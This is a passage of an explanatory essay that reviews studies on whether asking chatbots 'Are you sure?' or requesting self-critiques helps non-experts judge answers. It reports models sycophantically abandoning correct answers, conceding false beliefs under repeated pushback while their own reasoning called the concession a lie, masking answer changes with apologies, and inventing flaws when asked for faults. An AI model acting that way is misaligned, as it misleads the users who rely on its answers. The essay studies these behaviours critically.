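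The settings could matter too, but the paper doesn't give the reasoning effort, sampling temperature or maximum reply length. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found that it abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when its reply hit the length limit, compared with 12.4% when it finished. Hard questions may cause both long replies and reversals, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. A limit that cut off GPT-5.2's working could have had a similar effect. But Saadat and Nemzer say they kept the conditions identical, so to explain the difference between the two prompts, the limit would have to cut off more replies to "Are you sure?" than to "You are wrong!"

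Both authors work for TELUS Digital, which sells data services to AI developers. On a promotional page, *Certainty robustness*, the company invites readers to optimize their models' training and alignment. It benefits if developers worry about unstable answers, but that gives it no obvious reason to single out GPT-5.2. Until someone repeats the test with stated settings, the 72 is best treated as one reported case of extreme instability and a poor guide to GPT-5.2 in ordinary use.

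### What a reversal tells the user

Suppose a user knows only that Gemini 3 Pro gets 169 of 200 questions like theirs right. The odds that any one answer is wrong are 31 to 169, or about 0.18. The user types "Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the new odds:

odds of error after the reversal = odds of error before × (chance of a reversal if wrong ÷ chance of a reversal if right)

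The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often a signal appears when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A ratio above 1 means an error is more likely than it was before the signal, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely. Gemini changed 2 of its 169 right answers (1.2%) and corrected 7 of its 31 wrong ones (22.6%), so the ratio is about 19. Multiplying the initial odds of an error, 31 to 169 (about 0.18), by this ratio gives odds of about 3.5, or a 78% chance that the first answer was wrong.

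The true ratio could be higher, because the published counts leave out cases where a model swaps one wrong answer for another. The chance that the model abandons a wrong answer is therefore at least 22.6%. That chance can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of right answers that the model abandons.

| Model, after "Are you sure?" | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Likelihood ratio of a reversal |
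|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2% | 22.6% | 19 to 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.9% | 14.5% | 2.1 to 15 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 8.2% | 9.4% | 1.15 to 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.1% | 9.0% | 0.17 to 1.8 |

When a model changed its answer after the same three words, the change was strong evidence of an error from Gemini 3 Pro but weak evidence at best from GPT-5.2. At the low end of GPT-5.2's range, it was a reason to trust the first answer more. Gemini's figure rests on very few cases and would have halved if the model had abandoned four right answers instead of two. But luck can't plausibly account for the difference between Gemini's 2 abandoned answers and GPT-5.2's 72.

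These counts leave out cases where both the old and new answers were wrong, since choosing between them would not help the user. When GPT-5.2 changed its answer and one of the two was right, the first was right 72 times out of 78. For Gemini, the second was right 7 times out of 9. For Claude, the second was right 10 times out of 19, which is too even a split to help a user choose.

Even within a single model, the wording of a challenge affects how strongly a reversal suggests that the first answer was wrong. Claude abandoned 71% of its right answers after "You are wrong!", so a reversal was at most 1.4 times as likely when the answer was wrong as when it was right. After "Are you sure?", it was at least 2.1 times as likely, though reversals were much less common.

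What a user can infer also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If Gemini's ratio of 19 held for questions it gets right 99% of the time, a reversal would raise the chance that the first answer was wrong from 1% to only 16%, and the user should still prefer that answer. This may well be the case for a person asking simple factual questions.

### What standing firm tells the user

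People may find it reassuring when a model repeats its answer under challenge. In this experiment that reassurance was worth very little.

| Model, after "Are you sure?" | Chance of error before asking | After a reversal (at least) | After standing firm (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.5% | 77.8% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.5% | 52.6% | 32.6% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 63.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
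| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 7.7% | 50.0% |

Gemini stood firm on 167 right answers and at most 24 wrong ones. A user who saw it reaffirm an answer could lower their estimate of the chance of an error from 15.5% to 12.6%. The chance would be lower still if Gemini replaced some of those 24 with other wrong answers instead of standing firm. The other models' counts may be too high for the same reason, and the published counts for GPT-5.2 are not enough to tell whether the answers it stood firm on were more or less likely to be wrong than its answers overall.

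Firmness can be strong evidence that an answer is right only if the model usually drops its wrong answers, and many models don't. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trivia questions and then asked it to answer again. It was still wrong on 81 items. Repeating the request through the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. The request included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which may have discouraged corrections, but replying only "I think that's wrong" rarely fixed errors either.

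Tran also let the model abstain. It did so on 94% of the answers that had stayed wrong and 62% of those that had stayed right. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, so abstaining was only weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

Only telling the model the correct answer reliably repaired these errors, fixing 75–95% of them depending on the phrasing. A user who doesn't know the answer can't do this, and guessing is risky because a plausible wrong answer from the user overturned many right ones. Someone who suspects that Los Angeles is farther west is better off asking "Are you sure?" without naming the city. If they ask "Isn't it Los Angeles?", the model may agree only because they suggested it.

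### The question and the length of the reply

Doubt prompts look more useful in Lee's experiment. He tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions, followed each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and varied the token limit for the reply. On exam questions from many subjects, Qwen3-4B with up to 1,024 tokens abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 3.2. With only 96 tokens, the rates were 8.4% and 12.3%, and the ratio fell to 1.5. A user who asks for a one-line reply may therefore learn much less from whether the model changes its answer.

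On science questions, the same model with the same long replies abandoned 3.6% of right answers and repaired 49.6% of wrong ones, for a ratio of at least 14. Standing firm was also more informative here. The model kept only about half of its errors, so when it stood firm, the chance of an error fell from 14% to 8% or less. The ratio therefore changes with the subject even for a single model, and a non-expert has little idea which kind of question they have asked.

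Lee and Tran seem to disagree about whether an empty challenge repairs errors, but Lee let models work through the options at length, while Tran asked them to recall a name or date in a short phrase.

Lee also derives a rule for when users would gain by always accepting the second answer. If the model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, challenging it raises accuracy only when its first-answer accuracy is below *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B on the science questions, the threshold was 93.2% and the accuracy 85.9%, so the challenge helped. For OLMo-2 7B, the threshold was 74.2% and the accuracy 76.6%, and the challenge appeared to hurt slightly, though the difference could be chance. Saadat and Nemzer's counts give GPT-5.2 a threshold of 14%, so asking "Are you sure?" would have raised its accuracy only on a set of questions where it first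 got fewer than 14% right.

A model can abandon a right answer even when it gave that answer a high probability. Lee had access to the probability that each model gave its chosen option, and found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

### Apologies that change nothing

These calculations assume that the user can tell whether the model backed down, which often isn't obvious. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies to exam questions with a concession such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. Someone who read only the first sentence of each reply would often have misjudged whether the model had changed its answer.

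Larger chatbots do this as well. In TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*, a journalist disputed accurate answers about climate change. The free version of ChatGPT replied to false claims with phrases such as "You're partly right" and apologized for being too defensive, but its facts stayed in line with the scientific consensus. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models also obscured their corrections with affirmative and indirect wording in five languages.

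A user should therefore compare the content of the two answers and ignore their tone. This is easy with Reno and Los Angeles but much harder with a page of medical advice, where the second version may drop one warning and add another with neither change marked.

### Newer models and repeated pushback

Saadat and Nemzer tested four models, all since replaced by their developers. Tests on newer models suggest the problem persists, at least when the user keeps arguing.

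In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), one language model played a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the opening question contained a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the simulated user then gave a new argument for it at every turn. *SPINE* counted a collapse when the tested model stated the false belief as a general truth. By the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 Terra had collapsed in 25 conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 in 42, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 50 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51. By the last turn, the figures were 65, 74, 92 and 97. Each total includes between two and eight conversations in which the model's first reply did not give the correct fact.

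Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, even though Gemini 3 Pro was the steadiest model in Saadat and Nemzer's test. The two tests used different versions and different tasks, and a model that stays steady after one neutral question may not do so after two dozen arguments.

In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In its reasoning for that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues found the correct fact in the model's reasoning in 83% of the cases where DeepSeek gave in to a false belief, and in half of the cases where Claude Sonnet 5 did. A late concession is therefore poor evidence that the model has found a flaw in its answer.

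Emotional appeals weakened the model's position 44% of the time, compared with 22% for plain disagreement. Repetition seems to do less than argument. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports a University of Arizona study of older models, in which DeepSeek-R1 affirmed false statements 1% of the time when the researchers only repeated them and 22.2% of the time when they argued. A person who types "Are you sure?" two or three times supplies no arguments, so they may be less likely to talk the model into an error. SPINE is closer to the situation of a non-expert who shares a common misconception and defends it.

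TWiT.tv reports that researchers from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M also presented work on repeated pushback at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language technology. They found that enough pushback could make a chatbot repeat an obvious falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat. SPINE comes from the same two universities and shares a researcher, Tianyu Jiang, but it may not be the same study. The University of Cincinnati says AI companies have made substantial changes since the conference study.

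An informal test offers some support for that. Mikah Sargent, who presents TWiT.tv's programme *Hands-On AI*, asked GPT-6 for the capital of Australia and whether 51 is a prime number, then pushed back three times on each answer. The model kept its answer every time. Two easy questions can't establish much, though. When Sargent asked which of two friends was more to blame in a quarrel, he pushed back twice without adding any facts, and the model went from a firm verdict to "only slightly".

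A larger study had less encouraging results. Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, repeatedly disputed models' accurate answers about climate science, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. The accuracy of the 15 models fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and eight in ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the report gives no results for individual models in this experiment, so readers can't look up the chatbot they use.

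SPINE and the UNESCO experiment both challenge correct positions, so they show how often models abandon right answers but not how often they abandon wrong ones. The rate for right answers still limits the likelihood ratio. If a model abandons about a third of its right answers under some form of pressure, a reversal under that pressure can raise the odds that the original answer was wrong at most about threefold, even if the model abandons every wrong answer.

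By the same reasoning, users can roughly check how much a chatbot's reversals mean. Someone can ask it ten questions from a field they know well, type "Are you sure?" after each correct answer, and count the reversals. If the model abandons five of ten correct answers, its reversals probably mean little. If it abandons none, a later reversal may mean a lot, or the test questions may have been too easy. Qwen3-4B was less accurate on the exam questions than on the science questions, and it abandoned nearly four times as many right answers on them. Someone who tests a chatbot on easy questions is likely to trust its reversals too much on hard ones.

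## Do written critiques help people find flaws they would have missed?

A reply to a self-critique prompt usually contains objections as well as a verdict, and a good objection can point a reader to a flaw they had overlooked. The best evidence that this happens comes from two experiments at OpenAI, published in 2022 and 2024. The models in both are obsolete, so the results are a poor guide to the quality of today's critiques. The results are still useful because the researchers measured what people found when they read the critiques.

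### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a model to write summaries and to criticize them. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. Paid workers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then criticized the model's summaries, and the model learned to imitate the criticisms. Finally, they marked which of the model's criticisms were helpful, and the model learned to predict those marks. In one example, a summary described the setting of a story about a king as a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, since the king was Minecraft Steve.

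In the main experiment, workers received a summary and a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words that they had not seen before. They had to write as many different criticisms of the summary as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. Some worked without assistance, while others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, ranked by how helpful the model predicted they would be, and could adopt any of them with a click.

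Workers who saw the model's criticisms submitted about 50% more criticisms, including both their own and ones they adopted from the model, and took hardly any longer. They found something to criticize in 78% of the summaries written by the model, compared with 54% for workers without this help. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, and many concerned omissions, but the number of serious ones rose too.

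These figures alone can't show that people found more real flaws, because some workers may simply have clicked on plausible suggestions. Saunders and colleagues therefore had workers write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other workers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's help. The workers who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the aided ones. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

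This is good evidence that a model's critiques can help people find flaws. But every misleading summary had a flaw, so this test can't measure how often the critiques led people to reject a good summary. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

An earlier version of the experiment was closer to the decision a chatbot user faces. Workers compared summaries and chose the better one, and the researchers used the pooled choices of five unaided workers as the correct answer. Criticisms written by people made individual workers more accurate. The model's criticisms led to a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this version because it needed too much labelling, so it is unclear whether the model's criticisms helped people choose.

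### Recognizing a flaw without explaining it

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the model could explain the flaws it recognized. They had it write two summaries on the same topic and compared three ways of getting one:

- taking either at random, which measures how well the model produces summaries
- taking the one the model rated less likely to be flawed, which measures how well it recognizes flaws
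- having the model criticize both, having a person judge the criticisms, and taking the summary with the less serious valid criticism, which measures how well it explains flaws

Choosing summaries by the model's rating or by its criticisms generally gave better results than choosing at random. The rating worked better than the criticisms, so it reflected some information about which summary was worse that the criticisms did not convey. This gap was no smaller for larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the criticisms worked better than the rating, but there a program with the correct answers checked each criticism. That gave the criticisms an advantage they would not have with chatbot users, who have no such program.

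This suggests that non-experts could ask how likely the answer is to be wrong, as well as what is wrong with it. The 2022 rating was a probability taken directly from the model, which chatbot users can't see. Asking the model to state its confidence is a rough substitute, and GPT-5.2's stated confidence was somewhat informative.

### Critiques of code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each bug, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

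The researchers tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and a reviewer had already caught. The inserted bugs were more serious and harder to spot. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they spent about 50 minutes on each review.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. Ordinary ChatGPT, prompted for a critique, did too, which suggests that a model doesn't need special training to find flaws that skilled people miss.

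Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. On code with natural bugs, they wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and other contractors preferred the aided reviews 60% of the time. The contractors preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to the unaided reviews 63% of the time, so human editing did not make the critiques more popular. Editing did remove some of the invented bugs and nitpicks, which were much more common in the models' critiques than in people's.

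Someone editing a critique has to judge which of its objections matter. For example, CriticGPT reviewed a function that ChatGPT had written to open files only if they were in a folder called "safedir". It found a security hole: the code checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name, so a file in a folder called "safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't mention writing to them, and that its error messages might reveal sensitive details. It then insisted that the issues be fixed. A programmer can tell that the security hole matters much more than the other two objections, but someone who can't read code may not, because the critique states all three with equal confidence.

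CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues applied it to ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed the answer and the critique to a contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The 24% figure also means that about three-quarters of the reported problems were invalid or too minor to matter much, at least in the view of the people who checked them.

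### Catching more and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented problem. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

To control the trade-off between missing flaws and inventing them, the researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 partial and complete critiques of each answer and kept the one with the best score. The score combined the predicted human rating with a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus selected longer critiques, which missed fewer flaws but invented more. The researchers say they don't know what balance is best, even for their own use in training ChatGPT.

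How many possible flaws a critique should list depends on who reads it. If an experienced programmer can dismiss an invented bug in a minute, a long list takes little time to check and may reveal a serious flaw. The same list could leave a non-expert worse off. They can't dismiss anything with confidence, so each invented problem may lead them to reject a correct answer or spend an hour looking it up.

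McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped people identify correct answers. They collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, one of which passed the problem's tests and one of which failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code. Seeing critiques of both solutions did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic couldn't spot the bugs, since a model had needed many attempts to produce both a solution that passed and a failing one subtle enough to fool people.

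The OpenAI studies give strong support for critiques only when the task is to list flaws in answers that have them. When people had to choose between two answers, neither study found a clear benefit from a model's critiques. That choice is closer to what a non-expert faces after typing a self-critique prompt. The programmers in the second study also knew far more about the subject than a non-expert would.

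### Why asking for faults produces faults

Asking a model for faults implies that there are some, even more strongly than asking "Are you sure?" does. Training to follow instructions also encourages the model to report faults, since a model asked for three weaknesses fails at the task if it gives none. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) raises this problem with a prompt that asks a model to name three specific flaws in its own output. The model may list three matters of style because the prompt requires an answer.

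Saunders and colleagues trained their model to assume that a summary had flaws when it wrote a criticism. In training, the text before each criticism always answered "Yes" to whether the summary had any flaws, so they could later make the model criticize even a perfect summary. They could filter out bad criticisms using separate scores for whether a summary needed criticism and whether a criticism was helpful, but a chatbot user has no such filter.

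The wording of a question can change the verdict as well as the length of the list. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. In one prompt, they asked only for a yes or no on whether the program did what the task required. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table covers HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks. Its last column gives the likelihood ratio of a rejection, calculated from the other two.

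| Model and request | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 26.2% | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, verdict and explanation | 58.5% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, explanation and fix | 73.2% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict only | 26.2% | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict and explanation | 34.1% | 98.8% | 2.9 |
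| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verdict, explanation and fix | 36.0% | 99.4% | 2.8 |

Suppose 80 of 100 programs are correct. If GPT-4o only judges whether each program is correct, it rejects about 40, and nearly half of those are faulty. If it must also explain and fix any faults, it rejects about 79, and only a quarter of those are faulty. A reader who can't check the explanations then learns very little from a rejection, because it raises the chance that a program is faulty only from a fifth to a quarter.

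The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so writing out objections can't have caused GPT-4o's rejections. The instructions themselves must have changed the verdict. One possible reason is that the longest prompt required further work only if the model answered no. The effect varies by model, though. On the same tasks, asking for an explanation slightly reduced false alarms from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Small 3.1, but asking for a fix as well increased them.

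GPT-4o's acceptances were much more informative than its rejections. With the longest prompt, it accepted 27% of the correct programs and none of the faulty ones. When a model is strongly prompted to find faults and still finds none, that may therefore be a good reason to trust the answer. This holds only if the model can detect the kind of error in question, as GPT-4o could with these planted bugs but not with the error in its isotretinoin answer.

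False alarms can be hard to recognize from their content. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs. Almost half were claims that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would make it fail. Another 14% were based on a requirement that wasn't in the task. Complaints about style, which a reader might safely ignore, were rare.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a model that correctly answered that a math problem involved 17 circles. A second model, reviewing the answer, objected that the 17 sets of points would not all give different circles, citing the nine-point circle. The first model then changed its answer to 7. The nine-point circle is well known in geometry, so a non-expert who looked it up would have found the objection more convincing.

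### False alarms in newer models

Newer models can write mostly sound criticism, at least of scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers, then had twelve systems review those copies and clean ones. One prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, about as much as an ordinary user would type. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

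For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean copies were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The true rates could be higher, because language models made most of these judgments, with software checking calculations, and an earlier step had removed tentative objections.

Even when objections are accurate, a reader may not be able to tell from them whether a paper contains a serious error. GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the 15 clean machine-learning papers, almost nine per paper, and only 12 were clearly false. "Clean" here means only that nobody had inserted errors, and real papers have weaknesses of their own. An author could use such a list to improve the paper, but a non-expert deciding whether to believe the main result would find a page of valid complaints whether or not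 the paper had a serious error.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports an extreme case. A model acting as critic looked for errors in the reasoning behind geometry answers, without knowing which answers were right. It found fault with all 195 solutions that reached a wrong answer and 181 of the 195 that reached a right one, so its objections were very weak evidence that an answer was wrong (a likelihood ratio of about 1.1). Human reviewers checked 20 of its verdicts on right-answer solutions, including eight that found fault, and agreed with all 20. The objections seem to have been largely sound, but flawed reasoning often led to the right answer.

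In smaller studies, the rate of false alarms varied with the model and the prompt. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) tested whether models would find fault with correct database queries. A version of DeepSeek-R1 found fault with 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 33%, and o3-mini with none. The test used only 15 correct queries per model, and the differences were not statistically significant.

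*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for finding errors in written reasoning. With a prompt based on a list of error types, the model caught 48 percentage points more omissions than with a general prompt and raised no more false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection by another 11 points, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%. Better wording can therefore improve detection without adding false alarms up to a point, after which the model more often reports the requested fault where there is none.

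Models can be much more selective in their objections when nobody asks them to find faults. *RPCBench* (2026) tested whether 11 models would point out, unprompted, a faulty premise in a user's request for a recommendation. They did so in 49% of 4,400 responses to faulty requests and wrongly objected in 0.55% of 4,400 responses to sound ones, so an objection was about 90 times as likely when the premise was faulty. Models may be less willing to object to their own answers than to users' requests, but an unprompted objection probably still deserves more weight than one the user asked for.

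### From paid reviewers to ordinary users

OpenAI's critic models had special training, and the researchers ranked or selected their critiques before people saw them. An ordinary chatbot shows the first critique it writes. This difference probably matters less now, since even the ChatGPT of 2024 caught more inserted bugs than skilled reviewers, and current models are far more capable. The 2022 experiment also resembles self-critique prompting because the model criticized summaries it had written.

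Readers' access to the source text matters more. The workers in the 2022 experiment were not experts, but they had the passage in front of them. One summary of a news article included the claim that Los Angeles was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots. The model's critique was that this claim was not in the article. Anyone with the article could check this by searching for the ship's name. A user with only the chatbot's answer could not have told whether the claim or the critique was right.

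The workers' goal also differed from a chatbot user's. OpenAI paid them to find as many flaws as possible, so accepting a suggested criticism helped them finish the task. A user deciding whether to follow an answer may reject a correct one if they accept a mistaken criticism.

A later study, *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), found that people were less accurate than the models when they tried exam questions on their own, but more accurate than the models when they critiqued the models' answers instead. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, Qwen2.5-7B scored 46%, and people who critiqued its answers scored 53%. They scored 56% at the next stage, which involved critiquing critiques.

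These participants did better than they would have by always agreeing with the model, which the OpenAI studies did not show. But the model was small and wrong more than half the time, so that strategy was easy to beat. The participants could also work through at least part of the mathematics, whereas a non-expert may have no way to start. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people without specialist knowledge on a model that was right most of the time, and found that neither opposing arguments nor model-written research guidance gave an overall advantage.

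The results apply best to users who can check the objections against a source they have, such as a contract, a set of instructions or an article that the chatbot has summarized. Asking for the exact passage behind each objection can make checking faster. Saunders and colleagues found that highlighted quotations saved workers a little under a minute per summary but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting the words that the criticism shared with the passage saved almost as much time, and a user can roughly imitate this by searching for those words.

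## What happens when non-experts question the model themselves?

No trial seems to have tested lay users typing self-critique prompts, and experiments on reliance more often change what the chatbot displays than what the user asks. For example, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier studies that tested disclaimers, highlighted text and politeness. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) is slightly more relevant. Its participants looked for errors in AI-written plans using different aids to critical thinking, and those whose aid dealt with assumptions missed errors least often. But the researchers chose the aids, whereas chatbot users have to think of questioning the model themselves.

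The closest evidence is a 2022 experiment in which people read instructions that mentioned asking the model to criticize itself, and could then question it however they liked.

### People and a weak model together

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) tested whether non-experts could get reliable answers out of an unreliable assistant. The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people. Five answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other five answered questions from QuALITY, which tests understanding of texts about 5,000 words long. Most educated adults can answer the QuALITY questions after reading the text, but that takes 15 to 30 minutes, and the participants had only five minutes.

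Participants chatted with a model that Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant. They could reset the conversation, which removed earlier messages from the model's input but not from the participant's screen. The instructions for QuALITY suggested asking for the best arguments for or against each option (an opposing-case prompt) and asking the assistant "to critique its own previous responses". The MMLU instructions differed slightly. Everyone who used the assistant received such instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped.

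| Share of questions right | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People working with the model scored about 18 points higher on both sets than they would have by accepting its direct answers. They also scored about 10 points higher than the stronger version of the model, in which a scoring system picked the best of 20 attempts. Few experiments with non-experts have produced gains this large.

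The gains come from eight people, however. Bowman and colleagues dropped one participant from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the others and above the model. This makes sense in a study of non-experts, but it removed the people whom the model was least likely to help. The remaining eight each answered 100 questions with the model's help and saw the correct answer after every question, which chatbot users don't. This much practice and feedback probably made little difference, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work.

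### The questions people asked

Conversations about MMLU questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets, so participants were far more persistent than someone who asks "Are you sure?" once. Many of them asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One participant had to identify the type of legal provision in a deed that allowed later owners to build only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres. They asked the assistant to define a negative covenant, an affirmative covenant and a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and then asked which of them a limit on plot size would be. After a reset, they gave the assistant the whole question. It correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

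Asking for facts first works well for a non-expert because the definitions let them do some of the reasoning. Someone who has just read that a negative covenant is a promise not to do certain things can see that the deed contains one. One participant wrote that this approach also kept them from being "primed into believing false answers".

Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting between questions, to look for inconsistencies. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also noticed that it readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones.

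The QuALITY group used the assistant mainly to find things in the text. One participant thought the most reliable method was to ask a question and then request a quotation containing the answer. Even when the assistant paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that the participant could search for. It was less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was.

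Bowman and colleagues list the strategies that participants found helpful, and asking the model to critique itself is not among them. This is only weak evidence against self-critique, because the list summarizes notes from a handful of people using a 2022 model. The instructions had also warned participants that the assistant was very reluctant to contradict itself, which may have discouraged them from asking it to.

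Cross-examination could also mislead participants. One question asked which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. In separate conversations, one participant asked the model whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership had, and then whether authoritarian leadership had. The model answered that both statements were false, so the participant chose democratic leadership, although the correct answer was authoritarian.

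The resets did expose contradictions. In one reply the model ranked democratic leadership first and laissez-faire leadership last. In the other it ranked participative leadership ahead of democratic and authoritarian leadership last. A suspicious reader might have concluded that the model didn't know the study well. But the model ruled out the correct option in both replies, so a person looking for the answer that still stands after questioning will discard it.

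### Did the questioning help?

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2025 and proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. They sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both sets, participants were less likely to get a question right if they sent more than one message about it or reset the conversation.

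A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose that people working alone knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random from four options. To score 57.2%, they would have to know about 43%. If they answered those questions themselves and accepted the model's direct answer to the other 57%, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, their total would be:

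0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The actual score was 75.4%. On these assumptions, cross-examining the model added nothing.

The close match could be a coincidence, though. Questions that people can't answer are often hard for models too. If the model had been right on only 45% of them, the same strategy would have scored about 69%, leaving six or seven points to be explained by something else, perhaps the questioning. People also can't always tell what they know from what they are guessing, which would lower the strategy's score further.

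The message counts are also inconclusive. People ask more when a question is hard or the replies conflict, so long conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if every extra message helped. The tests treat 399 answers as independent although only four people gave them, so one talkative, less accurate participant could have produced part of the pattern. People who intended simply to accept the model's answer would have had little reason to send about five messages per question, unless they felt obliged to because they were paid by the hour.

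A better test would count how often people reached the right answer on questions they couldn't answer alone and the model got wrong at first. The experiment can't measure this directly because participants answered one set of 100 questions with the model and a different set without it.

Questioning probably did help with QuALITY. Participants sent an average of 4.53 messages when they were right and 4.54 when they were wrong, and the second set of data showed no clear difference either. The same calculation gives an expected score of 72% for people who answered what they knew and otherwise deferred, but participants actually scored 76.8%. The gap is small, and the calculation is too rough to be strong evidence. But it is also easy to see how questioning could have helped, because participants could check the model's quotations against the text, and their notes describe them doing so.

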